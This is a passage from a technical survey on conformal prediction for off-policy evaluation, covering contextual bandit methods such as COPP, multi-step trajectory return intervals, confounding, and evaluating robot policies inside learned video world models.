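Conformal regions can help a controller choose its next move, and they can also help someone decide whether to adopt a new policy by bounding its results before anyone runs it. The simplest case is the contextual bandit, the one-step setting of Malik and colleagues' LinUCB tests. The logged data are triples (x, a, y) of context, action and outcome, gathered under a behaviour policy π_b. The goal is a set C(x) that contains the outcome under a target policy π_t with probability 1 − α. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (Taufiq, Ton and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for this called COPP, which works for policies that choose actions at random and for continuous actions such as drug doses.

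### Averaging over the actions

When the prediction comes after the choice of action, weights on the context and action are enough, as they were for the robot's moves. In COPP the prediction comes before the policy has chosen, and a random policy may treat two identical patients differently. Taufiq and colleagues therefore leave the action out and work with pairs (x, y). Contexts arrive in the same way under both policies, but the distribution of outcomes in a given context changes with the policy π:

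P_π(y | x) = Σₐ P(y | x, a) π(a | x),

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous actions. The weight is the ratio of the two distributions,

w(x, y) = P_t(y | x) / P_b(y | x),

where the subscripts t and b stand for the target and behaviour policies. Unlike the robot's weights, this ratio compares two different mixtures of outcome distributions, so the outcome stays in it.

Suppose doctors at a clinic gave a new drug to 20% of patients with a certain context and the standard drug to the rest. A proposed policy would give the new drug to 80% of patients with that context. Of those who take the new drug, 90% recover within a week, compared with 30% of those who take the standard one.

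| Outcome | Old policy | New policy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers within a week | 42% | 78% | 1.86 |
| Does not | 58% | 22% | 0.38 |

The weight also equals the average of π_t(a | x)/π_b(a | x) over logged cases with the same context and outcome. This action ratio is 4 for the new drug and 0.25 for the standard one. Of the patients who recovered, 43% had taken the new drug, so their weight is 0.43 × 4 + 0.57 × 0.25 = 1.86. Averaging makes the weights less extreme, which raises the effective sample size of n logged cases from about 0.31n with the action ratios to 0.65n with the outcome weights.

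This method requires knowing how outcomes depend on actions, which Taufiq and colleagues estimate from a separate part of the log. They fit a model P̂(y | x, a), for example a neural network that outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and a second model of the behaviour policy if its probabilities are unknown. For each pair (x, y), they draw several hundred actions from each policy, average P̂(y | x, a) over each set of actions, and divide the new policy's average by the behaviour policy's.

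If P̂ were perfect, conformal prediction would be unnecessary, because one could simulate outcomes under the new policy and read off their quantiles. Taufiq and colleagues argue that COPP is less sensitive to errors in P̂ because it uses P̂ only in a ratio. An error cancels in this ratio only if it multiplies an outcome's density by the same factor for every action.

They also suggest a way to avoid the outcome model, but leave it for future work. A regression trained with squared error to predict the action ratio from x and y would learn the average ratio, which is the weight. This approach also requires the behaviour policy to have tried every action that the target policy might take.

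### Testing candidate outcomes one by one

Weighted conformal prediction places the new case's weight at an infinite score. In COPP, that weight depends on the outcome, which is not yet known, so Taufiq and colleagues test each possible outcome y in turn.

1. Compute w(x, y) as if y were the true outcome.
2. Find the weighted threshold q(x, y) from the calibration scores, with w(x, y) as the new case's weight.
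3. Put y in the set if its nonconformity score is at most q(x, y).

The threshold can differ from one candidate to the next. Coverage depends only on the test of the true outcome, and that test uses the correct weight. For continuous outcomes, Taufiq and colleagues test a grid of 100 values.

A larger weight raises a candidate's threshold. At the 90% level, the threshold is infinite for any candidate whose weight exceeds a ninth of the total calibration weight, so an outcome that is common under the new policy but almost absent from the log stays in the set whatever its score. Ordinary weights have little effect. With 1,000 calibration patients at the clinic, the total weight is about 1,000, so a candidate weight of 1.86 puts only 0.2% of the probability at infinity.

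With the true weights, the set contains the outcome with probability at least 1 − α, averaged over calibration sets and contexts. The theorem requires that every outcome possible under the target policy is also possible under the behaviour policy. Because this condition is on outcomes, it can hold even for an action that nobody has ever taken. For example, if the clinic had never used a third drug, but patients on it would have the same range of recovery times as patients on the other two, the true weights would be well defined. However, estimating them would mean relying on P̂ for a drug that is missing from the data.

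For estimated weights ŵ, Taufiq and colleagues extend Lei and Candès's bound to show that coverage is at least 1 − α − Δ_w, where

Δ_w = ½ E|ŵ(X, Y) − w(X, Y)|

and the expectation runs over data from the behaviour policy. As before, the factor ½ requires estimated weights that average 1, a condition that Wan, Li and Wu (2025), in *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits*, make explicit. Suppose the estimate is zero for an outcome that will occur in 10% of cases under the new policy, and correct for all others. Without rescaling, the formula gives a loss of 5 points. But if the set always misses that outcome and covers 90% of the rest, coverage is 81%, a loss of 9 points. With rescaled weights, Δ_w is 10 points and the bound holds.

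Nobody can compute Δ_w from the log, because it depends on the true weights. Taufiq and colleagues show that Δ_w is at most Γ² − 1 if P̂ is within a factor Γ of the true density everywhere and the weights contain no other error. For a 5% error in the density (Γ = 1.05), this bound is about 0.10, so a nominal 90% guarantee drops to about 80%. This is a worst case, and COPP did much better in their experiments.

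### Coverage and length in the experiments

Their first test was a simulation with four actions and normally distributed outcomes. In each context, the behaviour policy took one particular action 10% of the time and the other three 30% each. The target policy that differed most from it took that action 70% of the time. The table gives averages over ten runs for this target policy, with 5,000 calibration cases and a nominal coverage of 90%.

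| Method | Coverage | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| COPP, estimated weights | 91% | 9.97 |
| COPP, true weights | 90% | 9.59 |
| Conformal prediction without weights | 85% | 9.00 |
| Simulating outcomes from P̂ | 87% | 8.33 |
| One weighted interval for every context | 94% | 43.12 |
| An interval for each action, then their union | 96% | 11.40 |

COPP and the simulation method used the same kind of outcome model, so the comparison supports the claim that a ratio is less sensitive to the model's errors. The model also correctly assumed that outcomes were normally distributed. The single weighted interval is long because it is the same for every context. The union of the intervals from applying Lei and Candès's method to each action is too wide because it ignores how often the target policy takes each action.

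The second test used recommendations from the Microsoft Ranking dataset, with relevance scores from 0 to 4 as outcomes. The behaviour policy had a 50% chance of recommending the website that a classifier rated best, and the target policies had a 10% to 50% chance. COPP covered 89% to 91% of outcomes, while simulating from P̂ covered 96% to 99%. The coverage of unweighted conformal prediction rose from 91% to 96% as the target policy differed more from the behaviour policy, so ignoring a change of policy can also make the sets too large.

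Coverage was uneven across outcomes. In one breakdown, COPP covered 95% of cases with the highest relevance score, which made up 78% of the test set, but only 53% of cases with a score of 1, which were bad recommendations. Calibrating separately for each score raised coverage to at least 92.8% for every score and to 94.1% overall.

COPP's intervals can also be longer than necessary. Foffano and colleagues note that its usual score centres the interval on the old policy's outcomes, however far the new policy moves them. In a third simulation, Taufiq and colleagues shifted a continuous action by two standard deviations, which raised every outcome by 2 units. The shortest possible 90% interval is about 4.7 units long, but COPP's was 7.6 even with the true weights, because it had to extend equally in both directions to cover outcomes that had moved in one. Separate thresholds for the lower and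 upper ends, as Foffano and colleagues propose, would remove the excess given enough data. COPP's coverage also fell below 90% when the two policies overlapped little and the weights were estimated, but not when the true weights were used.

### One patient's outcome or the policy's average

The sets above are for the next outcome and need not contain the policy's average outcome. Suppose complications cost a patient nothing with probability 0.95 and $1,000 with probability 0.05. The set {0} has 95% coverage but excludes the average cost, $50. With data from 10,000 patients treated under this policy, a 95% confidence interval for the average would run from about $46 to $54, and no patient can have a cost in that range. More data would shrink the confidence interval towards $50 but would not change the prediction set.

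A patient deciding whether to accept the treatment will have one outcome, so she needs the prediction set. She should choose its level carefully, because a 95% set, unlike a 99% set, can omit the $1,000 bill. A hospital choosing a policy for thousands of patients needs the average. For example, if a second policy raised the risk of complications to 9%, the 90% prediction set would be {0} for both policies, but the second would cost $400,000 more over 10,000 patients.

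The literature sometimes blurs this distinction. For example, Foffano and colleagues say they aim to predict a policy's value, which they define as an expectation, but their theorem covers the total reward of a single run.

To estimate the average from a log, one can weight each outcome by its action ratio:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [π_t(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π_b(aᵢ | xᵢ)] yᵢ.

When the action probabilities are known, the expected value of V̂ is the target policy's average outcome. A concentration inequality then gives a margin of error for V̂. If outcomes lie between 0 and M and no action ratio exceeds B, the error is below BM√(ln 40 / (2n)) with 95% probability, by Hoeffding's inequality. For 10,000 patients, costs up to $1,000 and the clinic's largest ratio of 4, this margin is $54, which is more than the average cost. Foffano and colleagues say such intervals tend to be overly conservative.

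The bootstrap usually gives a much narrower interval. It samples from the original log with replacement to create many new logs of the same size, computes V̂ for each, and takes the middle 95% of these estimates. If complications are equally likely on both drugs, this gives a margin of about $8. The coverage is only approximate, and the interval will be too narrow if the original log contains few of the rare, expensive and heavily weighted cases.

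### When the log omits why doctors chose a treatment

All of these methods rely on strong ignorability, the assumption that failed when the robot's log omitted wet floors. Zhang, Shi and Luo (2022) call it "no unmeasured confounders" in *Conformal Off-policy Prediction*. Without it, a prediction set can be badly wrong no matter how much data there is.

Suppose half the patients at another clinic are severely ill, but the log doesn't record severity. Doctors choose between a strong drug and a standard one.

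| Patients | Given the strong drug | Recover on strong drug | Recover on standard drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| Mild | 10% | 95% | 90% |

In the log, 84% of patients on the standard drug recovered, because most of them were mildly ill. If a new policy gave everyone the standard drug, 60% would recover. COPP would learn the 84% rate from the log, so its 80% prediction set could contain recovery alone and would then cover only 60% of outcomes under the new policy. The bound with Δ_w still holds, since Δ_w is 24 points, but Δ_w can't be detected from the log. The standard drug also looks better than the strong one in the log, with 84% recovering against 63.5%, although 77.5% would recover if everyone got the strong drug.

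Randomized trials avoid the problem, and so do logs in which a program chose actions using only recorded variables. If the log contains indirect measurements of the hidden factor, such as a blood test that partly reflects severity, we may still be able to estimate the policy's average outcome. Bennett and Kallus (2019), in *Policy Evaluation with Latent Confounders via Optimal Balance*, show that no single set of weights is then unbiased for every possible outcome model, but they construct weights whose estimate converges to the true average as data accumulates. Their result concerns the average, so it gives no interval for an individual patient.

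Sensitivity analysis instead assumes a limit on how strongly the hidden factor could have influenced the doctors, and works out what could happen within that limit. Taufiq and colleagues mention two papers from 2021, by Jin and colleagues and by Yin and colleagues, that combine sensitivity analysis with conformal prediction to study how treatments affect individuals. The limit has to come from medical knowledge, because no one can tell from the log how much a missing variable mattered.

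### Methods without an outcome model

Zhang and colleagues avoid modelling outcomes by using only part of the log. For each logged case, they draw a second action from an auxiliary policy and keep the case if the two actions match. With the right auxiliary policy, the outcomes of the remaining cases have the same distribution in each context as under the target policy. Some contexts lose more cases than others, but weights that depend only on the context can correct for this. The method requires exact matches, so it cannot handle continuous actions such as doses.

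Wan and colleagues use rejection sampling, which also works for continuous actions. They keep each case with probability equal to its action ratio divided by B, the largest ratio. At the first clinic, where B is 4, they would keep every patient on the new drug and one in sixteen of those on the standard drug. The kept cases, a quarter of the log, are then an independent sample from the target policy, so ordinary conformal methods apply without weights.

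They use this sample to guarantee coverage for the particular log with a chosen confidence. For 95% confidence of at least 90% coverage, the clinic would need at least 29 calibration cases, which would take about 116 logged cases to obtain. In a simulation where COPP's outcome model had the wrong shape, COPP generally missed its 80% target, while the methods based on rejection sampling reached it in most runs. Raising the confidence to 99% lengthened the intervals only moderately.

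Rejection sampling fails if the action ratio has no upper limit. It therefore can't be used in Taufiq and colleagues' simulation with shifted actions, because the ratio of two normal densities with equal spread and different means grows without bound. When the ratio has a finite upper limit B, one can also keep the whole log without modelling outcomes by weighting the calibration cases by their action ratios and giving the new case a weight of B. Because B is at least as large as the ratio for any action the new policy takes, the threshold is never too low.

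*Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (Qiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers data still being collected by a policy that changes as it learns. The goal is to give each action a prediction set that would cover its outcome if the policy took that action in every context. Adaptive conformal inference, the online method of Gibbs and Candès, controls only the average miss rate over the actions taken. In one simulation with a rarely taken action, the method's nominal 90% sets would have covered only about 42% of that action's outcomes.

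Their correction keeps a separate level for each action and divides each miss by the probability of taking that action. A miss on an action with a 5% probability therefore counts as 20 misses, and rounds in which the policy takes another action add no misses for that action. If every action always has probability at least p, the coverage error after T rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(Tp). The proof assumes no hidden confounders.

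In a simulation with two actions, the coverage error for the worse action was 25 points with adaptive conformal inference, 2.7 with an online version of COPP, and 1.7 with the correction. When Qiao and colleagues supplied wrong action probabilities, the correction lost its whole advantage. A doubly robust variant, which also predicts how likely each set is to miss, kept the error at 3 points because its bias depends on the product of the two models' errors. On tests built from online shopping recommendations and stock returns, adaptive conformal inference was already within about 2.5 points of its target, and the corrections made little difference.

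## Predicting the return of a whole trajectory under a new policy

A course of treatment or a robot's delivery run involves many decisions, and each one affects the state in which the next is made, so the outcome to predict is the return of the whole run. Conformal prediction handles this easily as long as the policy stays the same. Under a new policy, each logged run has to be weighted by the product of its per-step likelihood ratios, and after a few dozen steps even a large log may contain almost no useful runs.

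### When the policy stays the same

*Conformal Prediction Intervals for Markov Decision Process Trajectories* (Dietterich and Hostetler, 2022) describes SQBOX, a method for telling a human operator how a run is likely to go before it starts. The operator picks a quantity b_h to track at each step h, such as the total reward so far. SQBOX splits the logged runs into three parts and computes a lower and an upper bound on b_h for every step. The whole run stays within these bounds with probability at least 1 − δ.

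1. On the first part, fit quantile regressions that predict a range for b_h at each step from the start state.
2. On the second part, measure how far b_h falls outside its range, counting zero if it is inside. Let σ_h be the standard deviation of these excesses at step h.
3. On the third part, give each run a single score, its largest excess after division by σ_h. Let β be the conformal quantile of the scores.
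4. For a new run, widen the predicted range at each step by βσ_h on both sides.

For example, the regressions might predict a total cost of 8–12 after ten steps and 30–50 after fifty. If σ_h is 0.5 at step ten and 3 at step fifty, a β of 2 widens the ranges to 7–13 and 24–56. The correction can only widen the ranges, so Dietterich and Hostetler recommend starting with fairly narrow ones.

Whole runs are exchangeable if the start states are independent draws from one distribution and the policy is fixed. The conformal guarantee then holds for any number of runs and any dynamics, without a dynamics model. As with whole-path margins, using one score per run can also give tighter bounds than a union bound. In a simulation with ten values and a correlation of 0.9 between each pair, 80% intervals from the union bound were 33% wider than those from a single score.

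Dietterich and Hostetler tested SQBOX on a simulated river with seven sections, each empty, planted with native trees, or invaded by tamarisk. A fixed policy removed tamarisk and planted native trees on a limited budget for 50 steps. They tried four coverage levels from 80% to 99% and four data sizes from 250 to 2,000 runs. On 5,000 test runs, SQBOX's coverage was never significantly below its target, while the quantile regressions without the correction fell short every time.

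The guarantee is an average over start states, so it would still hold if all the failures came from a group of start states with total probability δ. Dietterich and Hostetler counted failures by start state, using a stricter variant of the method at a nominal 90%. The failure rate was zero for several start states and about 13% for some of the more common ones. Every run that started with native trees in all seven sections fell outside its bounds. That start state has a probability of 1 in 2,187, so the test probably included two or three such runs, and the 2,000 training runs probably included one.

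### How the weights grow with the horizon

To get these bounds, someone has to run the policy first. If the logged runs come from a behaviour policy π_b instead of the target policy π_t, each run needs a weight. As with single moves, everything that is the same under both policies cancels, which leaves the product of the action ratios over all H steps:

ρ = [π_t(a₁ | x₁) / π_b(a₁ | x₁)] × … × [π_t(a_H | x_H) / π_b(a_H | x_H)].

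A target policy might choose one of two actions with probability 0.9 in every state, while the behaviour policy chooses each with equal probability. Each step then multiplies ρ by 1.8 if the logged action is the one the target policy favours and by 0.2 if it is not. The squared per-step ratio averages (1.8² + 0.2²)/2 = 1.64, so the effective sample size shrinks by that factor at every step. The table shows how this affects a log of 10,000 runs.

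| Steps | Largest possible ρ | Approximate effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 6,098 |
| 5 | 18.9 | 843 |
| 10 | 357 | 71 |
| 20 | 127,482 | 0.5 |

The effective sample size is only half a run because the log contains very few runs like those the target policy usually produces. The target policy takes the favoured action at least 18 times in 68% of its 20-step runs, but only about two of the 10,000 logged runs contain it that often. A typical logged run contains each action ten times and has a ρ of about 0.00004. If the new run gets the largest possible ρ as its weight, a finite 90% interval requires about 1.15 million logged runs.

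A policy's average return can be estimated without the product because it is the sum of the average rewards at each step. It is enough to know how much more or less often the target policy reaches each state and takes each action there, compared with the policy that collected the data. Foffano and colleagues suggest adapting this idea to conformal prediction in future work. It does not carry over directly, because the spread of the return also depends on how the rewards within a run vary together, as in the example of the jammed machine.

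### Merging runs with the same return

Foffano and colleagues extend COPP, the method for single decisions, to runs of a fixed length. As in COPP, the weight is an average of action ratios, here of ρ over all the runs with the same start state x and return y:

w(x, y) = E[ρ | x, y],

where the average is over runs of the behaviour policy. The method again tests each candidate return with its own weight.

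Merging helps less the more closely the return is tied to the actions. In the two-action example, let the favoured action earn 1 with probability 0.6 and the other action earn 1 with probability 0.4, independently of everything else. A step then earns 1 with probability 0.58 under the target policy and 0.5 in the log. The weight of a return y over 20 steps is 1.16ʸ × 0.84²⁰⁻ʸ, which never exceeds 20, and the 10,000 runs have an effective sample size of about 6,000. But if the favoured action always earned 1 and the other always earned 0, the return would equal the number of times the run took the favoured action. Merging would then change nothing, and the effective sample size would still be half a run.

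Foffano and colleagues prove that, with the true weights, coverage is at least 1 − α for any number of calibration runs, provided the target policy never produces runs that the behaviour policy could not. The guarantee is for the return of one run, not for the policy's value. With estimated weights, coverage can be lower by up to Δ_w, as for single decisions. This loss is the main difficulty for long runs, because estimating the weights brings back the problem that merging was meant to solve. Foffano and colleagues consider three ways to estimate them.

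One way to estimate the weights is to fit a model of the transitions and rewards to the log, simulate both policies from the same start state, and compare how often each one produces a return of y. This takes a great many simulated runs, because few of them produce any particular return. Taufiq and colleagues did something similar for single decisions, but Foffano and colleagues report that it does not work in Markov decision processes. They give no results for it, and elsewhere they say they left it out because it requires too much computation. Errors in the model would be another obstacle. The model that predicted the good state with probability 0.5 after either action was perfectly calibrated on its log, yet it would give every policy the same distribution of returns. All the weights would then be 1, so they would not correct for the change of policy.

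Another way is to average ρ directly over the training runs that have the same start state and return, which requires a finite number of start states and returns. Foffano and colleagues bound the resulting Δ_w using the range of ρ. For the two-action policies with 20 steps, one start state and 21 possible returns, guaranteeing a loss of at most 5 points with their bound takes about 10¹⁵ training runs for each return. The bound is very loose, but estimating the average is still hard because, for each return, it depends heavily on a few runs with an enormous ρ, which the log may not contain.

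The remaining option is to train a neural network to predict ρ from the start state and the return. With a long horizon, almost all the training values are close to zero and a few are huge, so the network tends to output zero everywhere.

### Letting the interval move

COPP's usual score compares a return with the lower and upper quantiles that a regression predicts for the behaviour policy:

s(x, y) = max(q_lo(x) − y, y − q_hi(x)).

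With threshold η, the interval runs from q_lo(x) − η to q_hi(x) + η, so it stays centred on the behaviour policy's range.

For example, suppose the behaviour policy's returns are normal with 90% of them between 80 and 120, and the target policy raises every return by 30. To cover 90% of the new returns, the upper end of the interval has to move from 120 to 145.6. The lower end then moves down by the same amount, from 80 to 54.4, where there are hardly any returns. The interval is about 91 units long, although the 40-unit interval from 110 to 150 would also cover 90% of the new returns.

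Foffano and colleagues use a separate score for each end of the interval, q_lo(x) − y for the lower and y − q_hi(x) for the upper, and take the weighted 1 − α/2 quantile of each as the threshold. In the example, the upper threshold is 30 and the lower threshold is −30, so both ends move up and the interval is the shorter one. The proof uses a union bound. The return falls below the lower end with probability at most α/2 and above the upper end with at most the same probability, so it misses the interval with probability at most α.

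Adding the two probabilities barely loosens the bound, because a return cannot be both too low and too high unless the interval is empty. The same fact repairs a slip in their proof that coverage is not much above 1 − α, which uses 1 − α instead of 1 − α/2 as the coverage of each side. However, the stricter level on each side requires more data. At 90% coverage, a candidate return automatically passes the test for one end if its weight exceeds a nineteenth of the total calibration weight, compared with a ninth for the single score.

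They also try using the return itself as the score, so the ends of the interval are weighted quantiles of the logged returns. This needs no quantile regression. But with plenty of data the interval is almost the same for every start state, so if the start state strongly affects the return, the interval will be too wide for some start states and too narrow for others.

Foffano and colleagues tested these scores on a simulated shop that stocks up to ten units of a product and faces random daily demand. The behaviour policy placed the optimal order with probability 0.6 and otherwise picked one of the 11 possible orders at random. The target policies picked at random with probabilities between 0.15 and 0.65, instead of the behaviour policy's 0.4. At either end of that range, weighting each run by its own ρ would cut the effective sample size by a factor of about 56 over 20 steps and 3,200 over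 40. The experiment instead used the average ρ over runs with the same start state and return.

Over 20 steps at 90% nominal coverage, the symmetric score kept its coverage for all the target policies, but its intervals grew longer as the target policy moved away from the behaviour policy. The new scores gave shorter intervals and better coverage. The baseline used weighted quantiles of returns from runs with the same start state, smoothed by the bootstrap, with no conformal correction. Its intervals matched those of the new scores when the two policies were similar, but became too short and were in the wrong place when the policies differed more, so its coverage dropped. Over 40 steps, the baseline reached 90% coverage only when the policies were nearly identical, and the conformal methods had better coverage. These results support using separate thresholds, but the shop has few states and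 both policies have known action probabilities, which makes the weights much easier to estimate than they would be for a robot.

### Keeping only the runs that agree with the target policy

Another approach is to keep only runs that, together, look as though the target policy had produced them. In *Conformal Off-policy Prediction*, Zhang and colleagues extend their matching method from one decision to several. They draw an action from an auxiliary policy at each step and keep a run only if every drawn action matches the logged one. The auxiliary policy's probabilities are proportional to π_t/π_b, so in each state an action is both logged and matched with probability proportional to π_b × (π_t/π_b) = π_t. The matched actions therefore have the target policy's proportions, and the weights for the surviving runs depend only on the start state.

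The method assumes that the logged actions depended only on the recorded history and that every action always had at least some minimum probability. For a single decision with known action probabilities, Zhang and colleagues prove coverage of at least 1 − α for any sample size. For several decisions, they claim this coverage only in the limit of large samples.

Even the claim for several decisions can fail, because the chance of a match can differ from state to state, so matching can favour runs that pass through certain states. Suppose all patients start in the same condition. Both policies act the same way at the first visit, after which half the patients improve and half get worse. At the second visit, the target policy gives everyone drug A, while the doctors in the log gave it to 90% of those who had improved and 10% of those who had got worse. All the improved patients recover and none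 of the others do, whichever drug they take.

Under the target policy, half the patients would recover. But 90% of the matched runs end in recovery, because matching removes most of the patients who got worse. The weights cannot correct this because every patient had the same start state. A prediction set with nominal 90% coverage could therefore contain recovery alone and cover only 50% of outcomes, however large the log.

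The gap disappears if the chance of a match is the same in every state, as it is when the behaviour policy picks actions uniformly at random. Wan and colleagues' rejection sampling avoids the problem if it divides the action ratio by the same upper limit B at every step.

In Zhang and colleagues' two-step simulation, the chance of a match at the second step varied between about 14% and 53% depending on the state, yet coverage was close to 90% in most settings, so the error can evidently be small. They also report roughly correct coverage for runs of three to five steps, but this is a weak test because the actions had little effect on the return. Each action changed the next state by at most 0.1, so even switching from one action to the other throughout would have changed the return by less than 0.2, about a third of its standard deviation. Their test on real data, from an experiment with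 two million users of a short-video app, involved a single decision per user and gave coverage between 89.6% and 91.0%.

Matching uses up data even faster than weighting. With two actions, about half the remaining runs match at each step. In the simulations, 500 of the 2,000 runs were for calibration. About 16 of those would still match after five steps and eight after six, but a finite 90% threshold requires nine. For the two-action policies with 10,000 logged runs, matching would leave about 312 runs after five steps and ten after ten steps, compared with effective sample sizes of 843 and 71 under weighting.

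Zhang and colleagues reduce the waste in two ways. One variant keeps all the runs and weights each by its probability of matching. The other repeats the random matching 50 or 100 times and combines the resulting intervals, which makes the result less dependent on chance. To get shorter intervals, they ran the second variant at a less strict level, where their theorem guarantees only 80% coverage for a nominal 90% interval, but coverage in simulations was still close to 90%. Neither variant avoids the exponential loss of data as the number of steps grows, which they leave as an open problem.

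They also leave predicting summed rewards to future work, suggesting a separate interval for each step's reward and that these intervals could then be combined. It would be simpler to treat the sum as the final outcome, because matching over a whole run works the same way for any quantity computed from the run.

### Weighting only the first few steps

Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, study returns that never end, with the reward at step h multiplied by γʰ. No finite log contains such a return. They therefore combine k observed rewards with a prediction of everything that comes later:

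G̃ = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹r_{k−1} + γᵏZ,

where Z is a random draw from a learned distribution of the return from the state reached after k steps. The weight then needs only k action ratios, along with a ratio that corrects for the difference between logged states and the start states of interest. Any step of a logged run can serve as a starting point, so a 30-step run gives 26 overlapping segments of five steps.

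The learned model predicts returns instead of next states. It stores a set of quantiles for each state and action. After each logged transition, it adjusts them towards the observed reward plus γ times the quantiles for the next state and an action from the target policy. The model therefore learns the target policy's returns without likelihood ratios. Its quantiles would give a prediction interval, but without a coverage guarantee. Gan and colleagues correct this interval by using the distance between G̃ and the model's mean prediction as the nonconformity score.

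This means that they calibrate the model partly against its own output. If the predicted returns are wrong, the calibration outcomes are wrong too, by an amount that shrinks with γᵏ. Their theorem puts a limit on the damage. As the number of logged runs goes to infinity, coverage is at least

1 − α − ½E|ŵ − w| − √(2Lγᵏ E[W]).

The third term is the loss from estimated weights. In the last term, L is the highest value of the return's probability density, and W is the Wasserstein distance between the true and learned return distributions in the worst state. This distance is the smallest average amount by which the returns in one distribution must be moved to obtain the other.

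A larger k reduces the effect of model errors but makes the weights more extreme. The table shows this trade-off for the two-action policies at 90% nominal coverage, assuming exact weights, normally distributed returns and a W equal to a tenth of the returns' standard deviation. The last column also assumes 10,000 independent segments and no correction for the start states.

| k | Guaranteed coverage, γ = 0.8 | Guaranteed coverage, γ = 0.99 | Approximate effective sample size |
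|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 62% | 6,098 |
| 5 | 74% | 62% | 843 |
| 20 | 87% | 64% | 0.5 |

These are worst cases, and actual coverage may be much better. But they show that the method avoids the problem of a long horizon only when future rewards are heavily discounted. With γ = 0.99, the first five rewards account for less than 5% of the total discount weight, and γᵏ takes 229 steps to fall to 0.1.

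Gan and colleagues say at one point that their framework enables "finite-sample statistical guarantees", but both of their theorems hold only in the limit. This matters because the method gives no warning when data are scarce. It draws calibration segments at random in proportion to their weights and takes a quantile of their scores, without assigning the new case's weight to an infinite score. If one segment has nearly all the weight, most of the draws are copies of it, and the method still returns a finite interval, whereas weighted conformal prediction with the largest possible weight for the new case would return an infinite one.

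The experiments used a system with two states and one with continuous states, with γ = 0.8 and 30-step runs. For k from 1 to 5, the method's coverage was close to 90% with and without a change of policy, while coverage from the learned quantiles alone was too low. The intervals became longer as k grew. In Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, coverage was also close to 90%, although the returns are discrete and the theorem's condition on the density does not apply.

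But the policy changes were mild. In the two-state system, the target policy switched states with probabilities 0.5 and 0.7 instead of 0.4 and 0.8. Weighting five steps would reduce the effective sample size by at most about a quarter, and weighting all 30 would reduce it by a factor of only three to six. After 30 steps, γʰ is about 0.1%, so whole runs would have contained almost the entire return. A method that weighted whole runs might also have done well.

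Gan and colleagues leave the choice of k open and suggest checking whether the intervals are stable for k from 1 to 5. With γ = 0.8, stability would be reassuring because the observed rewards' share of the discount weight rises from 20% at k = 1 to 67% at k = 5. With γ = 0.99, all five intervals would depend almost entirely on the same predicted returns, so they would agree even if the return model were badly wrong.

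## Evaluating a policy inside a learned world model

When too few logged runs resemble those of the new policy, an engineer can fit a model to the log and run the new policy inside it. This direct method needs no likelihood ratios, so a long horizon does not reduce the amount of usable data, but the model's errors carry over directly into the estimate. Roboticists have begun to do this with world models that generate video. They let a policy control a robot in generated scenes, score the videos and use the average score in place of real trials. Real trials are slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang et al., 2026) cites an evaluation in which 2,500 runs took 100 hours of human work.

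### Running the policy in generated video

*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) introduced the system now known as WorldGym.

1. The policy receives a camera image of the starting scene and a written instruction, and outputs one or more actions.
2. The world model generates the images that the camera would record during those actions.
3. The policy receives the newest image and acts again, and this repeats up to a time limit.
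4. GPT-4o, a language model that also accepts images, receives a selection of the frames and judges whether the robot completed the task.

The estimated value is the share of simulated runs that GPT-4o judges successful. More runs bring this share closer to the judged success rate inside the world model, but that rate may differ from the robot's real success rate.

Quevedo and colleagues argue that one world model can work for every policy and task because the same physical laws apply to all of them, but the training data show only what happened under the policies that produced them. Their first experiment, which shows how much this limitation matters, used the LIBERO simulator in place of the real world. They trained the world model partly on runs of a policy called OpenVLA, then evaluated OpenVLA and three versions of it with random noise added to the actions.

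| Policy | Tasks | Success in LIBERO | Success in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Spatial | 91% | 69% |
| OpenVLA | Object | 72% | 56% |
| OpenVLA | Goal | 56% | 28% |
| OpenVLA | Long | 47% | 16% |
| OpenVLA, noise 0.1 | All | 9% | 50% |
| OpenVLA, noise 0.2 | All | 6% | 28% |
| OpenVLA, noise 0.5 | All | 0% | 12% |

The estimates are too low for the familiar policy and far too high for the noisy ones. Quevedo and colleagues stress that the world model preserves the order of the four task groups and of the three noise levels. However, it does not preserve the order between the two halves of the table. OpenVLA's average success rate, weighting the task groups equally, is 67% in LIBERO but 42% in the world model, below the 50% estimated for the least noisy version. That 50% has a standard error of 15 points, so the reversal could be chance, but the world model still fails to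 reproduce a gap of more than 50 points in LIBERO.

Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared the world model with real robots in *WorldGym*, the final version of the paper. According to a summary on the website Paper Notes, they tested three policies on 17 tasks with ten real trials each. RT-1-X succeeded in 18.5% of real trials and 15.5% of simulated ones, Octo in 20.0% and 23.8%, and OpenVLA in 70.6% and 67.4%. The correlation between real and simulated per-task success rates was 0.78.

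Here the predicted success rates are about right, and so is the ranking. With 170 real trials per policy, each real success rate has a margin of error of six or seven points, so all three differences between predicted and real rates could be noise. For the same reason, the real trials cannot establish that Octo is better than RT-1-X, so the matching ranking mainly confirms that OpenVLA is far ahead of the other two.

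### Ranking and level in other systems

Google DeepMind ran the largest test of a single laboratory's world model against real robots. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted the video model Veo 2 to generate four camera views of a two-armed robot. They used it to compare eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each simulated run lasted eight seconds, and people scored the videos. The simulated results ranked the policies accurately, but the policies' success rates were lower in simulation than on real robots.

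They measured the ranking with the mean maximum rank violation. A policy's maximum rank violation is the largest real difference in success rate between it and any policy that the model ranks on the wrong side of it, or zero if there is none. The measure averages this over all policies. If three policies really succeed 20%, 25% and 70% of the time and the model swaps the first two, the result is (5 + 5 + 0)/3, or 3.3 points. Swapping the last two gives 30 points. A model that halved every success rate would still have a correlation of 1 and no rank violations, because neither measure depends on the predicted success rates being close to the real ones.

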